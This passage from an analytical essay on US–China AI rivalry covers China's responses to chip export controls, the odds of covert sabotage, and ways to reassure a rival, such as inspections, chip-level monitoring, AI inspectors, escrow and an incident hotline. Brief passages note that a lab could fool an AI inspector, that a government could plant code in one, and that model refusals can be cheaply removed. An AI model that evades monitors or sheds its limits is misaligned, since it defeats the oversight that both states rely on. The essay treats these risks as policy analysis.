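| September–October 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to companies' subsidiaries | Widens the rare earth controls sharply |
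| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 mineral ban for about a year |
| November 2026 | Restricts rented computing power | Threatens countermeasures, but extends both pauses by about two months |

Rare earths give China leverage because it produced 91% of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China's October 2025 export controls worked, at least for a while, in that the United States suspended a rule that would have affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

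China got this concession without hurting anyone or risking a military response. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* goes straight from spying to covert sabotage and leaves out trade retaliation. A rival that has lost access to a technology can also retaliate through trade, provided it makes something the leader needs.

### What happened when the truce ran out

The trade truce was meant to last a year. On November 9, 2026, China extended its pause on the rare earth controls to January 10, 2027. The American rule on rented computing power came a week later, breaking what NDTV Profit calls a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals. American officials, for their part, complained that Chinese shipments of rare earth magnets were smaller and slower than promised.

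China's response was mild. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted. On November 18, the day after both statements, Xi greeted Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on November 24 China also extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony export ban until January 27, though exports for American military use remain prohibited.

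Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks Beijing saw divisions in the Trump administration and wanted to stay on good terms with the president himself. Beijing may also be saving its leverage for later. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that on November 30 China imposed global export controls on some advanced robots and their components, citing national security. The controls may have been partly retaliation, but China didn't describe them that way.

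This episode resembles Fearon's commitment problem on a small scale. The United States, the stronger side in chips, had accepted limits on its behavior and then tightened its restrictions when it saw a reason to. China kept bargaining instead of escalating, perhaps because it still had minerals to bargain with and could bear the loss.

### Turning down chips it could buy

In late 2026 China was also refusing some of the American technology it was allowed to buy. Washington had approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. But about 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big companies had received only about 10,000 each.

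Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but said on November 17 that it was no longer shipping them. The company gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

Beijing's refusal is some of the best available evidence of how urgent it thinks the AI race is. A government that expected an American lab to gain a decisive advantage within a year or two would have strong reason to let its companies have 600,000 powerful chips. The Chinese government preferred to protect its own chipmakers and reduce its dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. It appears to be planning for a long competition, though this approach could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that the next two years would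 decide the race.

### How Chinese officials and scholars describe US policy

China's public complaints are about being held back. On December 1 the Commerce Ministry described the limits on rented computing power as an attempt "to suppress China's artificial intelligence development", according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. In July it accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". Gokce (2026) reports in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* that a Foreign Ministry spokesman, asked about the Kimi K3 dispute, attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

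None of these officials said that American AI threatened China's survival. Neither did the ministries that responded to the November rule on rented computing power, although the rule used the term "super intelligence" for the technology it controlled. The ministries treated the rule as an unfair trade measure. This is only modest evidence that China's leaders are calm, since a frightened government might hide its fear.

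Zhu Feng, dean of the School of International Studies at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg that the Shenzhen summit was the friendliest Trump and Xi had held that year, but would not change America's fundamental choice to compete with China. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they expect more restrictions whatever they do. That would give them a reason to invest at home and make American assurances about AI harder to believe.

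### Has denial led to sabotage or force?

China is not publicly known to have used sabotage or force because the United States denied it technology. Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American infrastructure began before the 2022 chip controls and look much more like preparation for a war over Taiwan than a response to being denied technology.

| Denial | Building at home | Getting around it | Spying | Trade retaliation | Sabotage or force |
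|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space cooperation, 2011 | Own station, already planned | Other partners | Continued as before | None known | None known |
| Supercomputer chips, 2015 | Sunway, new chips for Tianhe-2 | Chinese-designed chips made in Taiwan until 2021 | Not clearly linked | None known | None known |
| AI chips, since 2022 | State funds, Huawei and SMIC chips | Smuggling, rented computing power, mass querying of models | Continued, link unclear | Gallium, germanium, rare earths | None known |

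The last column is nearly conclusive about open force, because nobody could have missed a missile strike on a chip factory. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, which can stay hidden for decades, as Fast16 did.

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that technology denial has led China to sabotage an American project, and a 20% chance that outsiders would have found out by now if it had. Hearing of no sabotage should lower the first estimate only to about 44%. If the chance of discovery were 80%, the estimate should fall to about 17%. The true chance of discovery is unknown, but Western governments have exposed many Chinese hacking operations, nearly all for spying or for positioning in case of war. That makes a large, sustained campaign of sabotage over chips unlikely, though it can't rule out a few successful operations.

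China also had a good reason not to attack the chip industry. Its companies were buying, renting and smuggling chips made in the factories it would have had to sabotage. A rival that still steals or copies an American lab's models has a similar reason not to attack the lab.

### Why a chip ban differs from blocking theft

In all three cases, China responded to being denied US technology by building its own. In the case where it had the most leverage, it also retaliated and then negotiated. Critics of hardening assume that a shut-out rival's next best option is sabotage or attack, and China's record counts against that assumption. But the comparison is limited because hardening a lab differs from banning exports.

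A chip ban is public and takes away goods that companies could legally buy, so China can protest, retaliate openly and ask for the ban to be lifted, as it did before the November 2025 truce. It can't publicly demand that Anthropic restore its spies' access to Claude's weights. If it restricted rare earths and gave some other reason, American officials might not understand what it wanted, and they could hardly agree to allow the theft. Negotiation is much less useful when one side can't admit what it has lost, so a rival blocked from theft might be quicker to use covert methods.

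The secrecy of theft could also make a rival less likely to react at all. Chip bans anger the Chinese public and companies, and Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan. Better lab security involves no public insult, so Chinese leaders would be under little pressure at home to respond to a failed theft that nobody had heard about.

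Distillation falls between the two. China defends it as normal industry practice, so Beijing could openly retaliate against American sanctions meant to stop it. Beijing would have less to object to if labs instead got better at spotting and blocking the fraudulent accounts used for it.

China was also never fully cut off. It lacked the best chips, but it could smuggle some, rent others, and learn from American models by querying them. In the earlier model of the rival's choice, these routes would keep t fairly high, where t is the chance of getting something close to the leader's technology. The critique concerns a rival that has lost nearly all of these routes. If Washington enforces the November 2026 rule well, it will bring China somewhat closer to that point, though China would still have its own labs and chipmakers.

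Time matters even more. China needed two or three years to build its own technology for the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and more than a decade to build its own space station. It could wait because neither gap threatened its security. If Chinese leaders thought an American lab was a year from fully automating its research, a new chip fund would produce results too late to help them.

The stakes have also been much lower than those in the critique. Under the model's invented numbers, a rival would attack after hardening only if falling behind would hurt it at least about two thirds as much as the leader gaining a decisive advantage would. China's losses so far have probably been much smaller than that, so both supporters and opponents of the critique would have predicted that China would not attack over supercomputers or H200 chips. Its restraint after these ordinary setbacks is a poor guide to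 what it would do if it feared a permanent one.

China's leverage may not last either. Trump said in November that within ten months the United States would have all the rare earths it needed. That seems optimistic, given how much of the world's refining China controls. But if the United States ends its dependence on Chinese minerals, China will lose its strongest response short of sabotage, possibly just as American labs become secure enough to stop its spies.

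## Can a state protect its models and still reassure its rival?

A lab that has shut out spies can still choose to give a rival state some information about its AI project, such as a list of its data centers or its models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities. This is called sanctioned transparency. The leading state could also give up some of its power to use its AI against the rival. If either approach worked well enough, the rival could lose access to the leader's models without gaining a reason to attack.

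### Protection, threats and reassurance

RAND's Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to avert attacks on AI projects into three approaches. "Protect and preempt" makes an attack unlikely to succeed, through air defenses, concealment, hardening and spare capacity, or even by destroying the rival's weapons first. "Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation to make an attack do the rival more harm than good. "Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive, for example through shared technology or openness about a project. In the earlier model of the rival's choice, protection lowers the chance that a strike succeeds, threats raise the harm the rival expects if it strikes, and reassurance lowers the loss it expects if it waits.

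Mueller points out that when an attack costs almost nothing, a state may try it even if protection makes it almost certain to fail. This applies to theft defenses too, so better security may reduce successful hacking much more than it reduces attempts.

Threats of retaliation can be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for the armed forces that would carry them out. They work poorly against covert sabotage, because the attacker may expect to escape blame. Mueller mentions that a state could make its threats more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, where a strike would look more likely to escalate, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites.

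Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." The conflict is most direct when protection involves secrecy. A secret data center is harder to bomb, but a rival that discovers one will wonder how many others there are. Openness may calm the rival, but it may also help it attack.

A state can take many protective measures without alarming its rival. Spare computing capacity gives its owner little extra power to attack, and Mueller considers the ability to trace attacks desirable under all three approaches. Theft defenses that only stop copying are similarly harmless.

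Mueller also suggests that China may have no interest in attacking. It could be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then obtain the technology through espionage and expect to make better use of it than they do. That peaceful strategy depends partly on espionage, which hardening would block. If China's other ways of catching up were too slow, the United States would need to give it another reason to be patient.

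### Why inspection can backfire

An inspector who learns enough to reassure his government may also learn enough to help it steal or attack. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) examines this tension between transparency and security. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that the tension puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

Civilian and military AI can look identical from outside, so an inspector may have to examine a system's code and data to tell them apart. But because AI is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, the inspector could also learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspections expose much less, since a visitor to a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which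 inspects nuclear sites, would fail.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognizable, for instance by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of valuable markets. The cartel could help governments track weapons, but a frightened rival would worry most about a lab's automated research, which needn't be military. They also assume that no major power will get far ahead and that breakthroughs will be fairly public, while the critique of hardening concerns a world in which neither is true.

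The claim that the security costs of transparency "inevitably outweigh" its benefits is too sweeping. Proving that a model has no military use might require disclosing almost everything, but showing how many chips a project has would reveal far less, and a rival might still learn that the project is smaller than it had feared.

The risk also depends on what kind of information leaks. With the earlier invented numbers, a strike after hardening benefits the rival by 9.25 and harms it by 6. Suppose inspections convince the rival that the project's chance of bringing a decisive advantage is 10%, not 20%. The benefit of a strike falls to about 4.6, which is less than the harm, so the rival waits. But if inspectors also discover which transformers the project depends on, and this raises the chance of a successful strike from 50% to 70%, the benefit rises to about 6.5 and the rival attacks.

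A leak of research methods, by contrast, helps the rival catch up, which weakens its motive to attack but undoes some of the hardening. To prevent war, an inspection agreement should therefore guard information about a project's physical weak points even more closely than its methods.

### What each tool would show a rival

The Open Skies Treaty is a useful model for limiting what inspections reveal. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, but Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. In 1992 NATO members and former Soviet bloc countries signed a treaty allowing unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. The treaty limited the cameras' resolution to about 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's design. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021,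 so states can end such access by withdrawing.

Flights over data centers would add little to what satellites already show. Agreeing on how much detail an inspector may see would be more useful. The table roughly assesses five tools that could apply this idea to AI.

| Tool | What the rival learns | What may leak | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites and computing power | The most a project could do with its known chips | Locations and weak points | Not for AI, though missile treaties have used similar lists |
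| Monitoring built into chips | How many chips worked together, or whether a project kept to a limit | Flaws that hackers could exploit | No, and it may take several years |
| Inspection by an AI system | A yes or no to an agreed question | Very little, unless someone has tampered with the system | Not in a form rivals could trust |
| Outside evaluators | What unreleased models can do | Whatever evaluators remember or pass to spies | Partly, since outsiders test some models, but not on a rival's behalf |
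| Hotline | What the other government says about an incident | Only what the caller reveals | Agreed in September 2026, with details unsettled |

Declaring large sites would give up the least secrecy, because satellites can already find most of them. Proving that the list is complete would be harder. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centers might require tracking large amounts of computing power within the United States.

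Monitoring built into chips could reveal less about a lab's methods than a human visitor would. Some researchers propose "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms in AI chips that would enforce agreed limits on the chips' use. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop. China would also have to trust chips designed by American companies. The United States might have to earn that trust by letting Chinese experts study the mechanisms closely, which could also teach them how to break them.

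An AI inspector could read a lab's code, logs and weights without letting any person see them. It might check whether the lab was using more than an agreed number of chips for automated research, report only the answer, and then erase itself. Nuclear scientists have built prototypes of a similar device that examines a warhead and shows only a green or red light.

Trusting an AI inspector would be harder. The lab might learn to fool it, and the government that wrote it might hide code in it to steal or corrupt the weights. Patell and Guest describe a related problem with weapons that could fire only after an enemy attack. Each government would have reason to push for triggers that it secretly knew how to trick.

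Good security could make inspection more trustworthy. An inspector has to know that the model it examined is the one the lab uses. The digital fingerprints and tamper-proof logs that protect against sabotage could help show that nobody has replaced or altered the model since the last inspection. A lab with poor security would have trouble proving this even if it were honest.

Outside evaluators could come closest to telling a frightened rival what it most wants to know by testing the models that a lab uses only internally. They could give the models tasks without holding a copy of the weights. The main risks are that the lab gives them a weaker model to test, or that the evaluators are spies.

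### Promising not to dominate

If the leader is close to a decisive advantage, transparency will only confirm the rival's fears. The leader would then have to persuade the rival that it won't use that advantage to destroy other states, a strategy Patell and Guest call "restraint". This strategy faces the two problems mentioned earlier: today's penalties may mean little to the leader once it is far stronger (a "power shift"), and its intentions may change (a "type shift").

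A state might reassure its rival with a costly signal, an action expensive enough to show that a promise is sincere, but Patell and Guest find that simply spending money doesn't work here. In their model, the leader may be restrained or aggressive, and the rival must decide whether to attack before it knows which. An aggressive leader would pay for the signal as willingly as a restrained one, because it also wants to avoid an attack before it is ready.

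A promise that puts the leading state's reputation at stake works better in theory, because the state is penalized only if it breaks the promise. The penalty may still be too small, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they thought the United States had gained from it.

Patell and Guest suggest several modest steps that could be more convincing together than alone. The United States could:

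- write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave
- appoint leaders with a record of restraint
- give Congress more oversight of first strikes and covert action

These steps could backfire if new rules on AI-derived weapons convinced a rival that such weapons were coming.

A more ambitious approach is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make domination impossible instead of only discouraging it. For example, the United States might build AI systems that could not design decisive weapons, or that refused to. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals. Even a model that kept its limits might help design a successor without them. Ordinary research might also produce inventions that the United States could turn into weapons without further help from AI.

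Patell and Guest's most concrete proposal is escrow, in which the United States would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it broke its word. If the third party had to return it on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to break its word. Patell and Guest therefore favor placing many AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them. An American government strong enough to dominate its rivals might take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

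Escrow conflicts with protection from theft, because the host's spies might be able to steal models running on those chips. The United States could reduce that risk by running only older models there. It would still lose valuable hardware if it broke its promise, but the host could not disable its best models, which would stay at home.

Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like escrow today. They are more hopeful about partial reassurance, in part because a rival may expect to catch up eventually, so a promise would only have to hold until it did. In the earlier model, a guarantee that removed just over a third of the loss the rival feared would be enough to prevent a strike after hardening.

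### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On September 20, 2026, American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). That week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. Using that name for all AI could make it harder for Chinese analysts to tell when American officials mean the kind that would threaten China.

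The channel's value depends on what counts as an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, who asks whether a stolen model would qualify. If it did, a leading state that discovered a theft could demand an explanation before retaliating, though the thief would probably deny it.

The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into the other country's infrastructure without orders. Their owner would need a way to show that it hadn't ordered an attack. A hotline would let it explain quickly, but a government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation.

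In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did say he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could help sanctioned transparency, because a government can't interpret a rival's test scores without knowing how the rival tests its models.

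When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

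Trump announced "joint guardrails" the same day, but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). That remark went against Mueller's earlier advice that a leading state should not oversell the military power of AGI to an insecure rival.

The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for November 27, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The announced measures might help prevent a war over an accident, but none would show either government what the other's unreleased models can do.

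### Whether reassurance should come first

Unless governments plan otherwise, labs will likely harden their security faster than states reassure their rivals. A lab can limit outgoing data on its own, but monitoring built into chips requires new technology and an agreement between rivals.

The order of hardening and transparency can matter even if the final result is the same. In the earlier model, the rival loses 6 by striking, and the benefit of a strike is 4 while theft is easy. If the leader hardens first, the benefit rises to 9.25, then falls to about 4.6 once transparency halves the rival's estimate of the danger. If transparency comes first, the benefit falls to 2, then rises to about 4.6 after hardening. The rival has a reason to attack only if hardening comes first, and only until transparency lowers its estimate of the danger.

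A rival that can steal what it wants has little reason to negotiate for inspections, especially if it would have to admit inspectors in return. Inspectors could also make an insecure lab even easier to steal from. Some hardening may therefore be necessary before either government takes authorized transparency seriously.

Mazarr thinks mutual promises not to attack AI projects could provide a basis for further confidence-building measures, though he concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. It would be safer to delay the concealment in his strategy until the other measures were working, if the United States attempted it at all.

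A leading state can avoid much of the danger by pairing security measures with disclosure. For example, it could start publishing internal test results before it isolates its researchers. It could also tell its rival in advance what the new security would involve, so that the rival doesn't take a lab's sudden silence as a sign of a breakthrough.

None of this is a reason to delay basic security against criminals. Even stronger hardening would do little harm while the rival isn't very worried, and China's leaders may not be very worried yet. But clear signs of automated AI research could frighten them within months, while trustworthy inspection could take years to develop. If American labs were already very secure when that happened and no inspection system existed, the US government would have to improvise one during a crisis or leave China's leaders unsure what the labs were doing.
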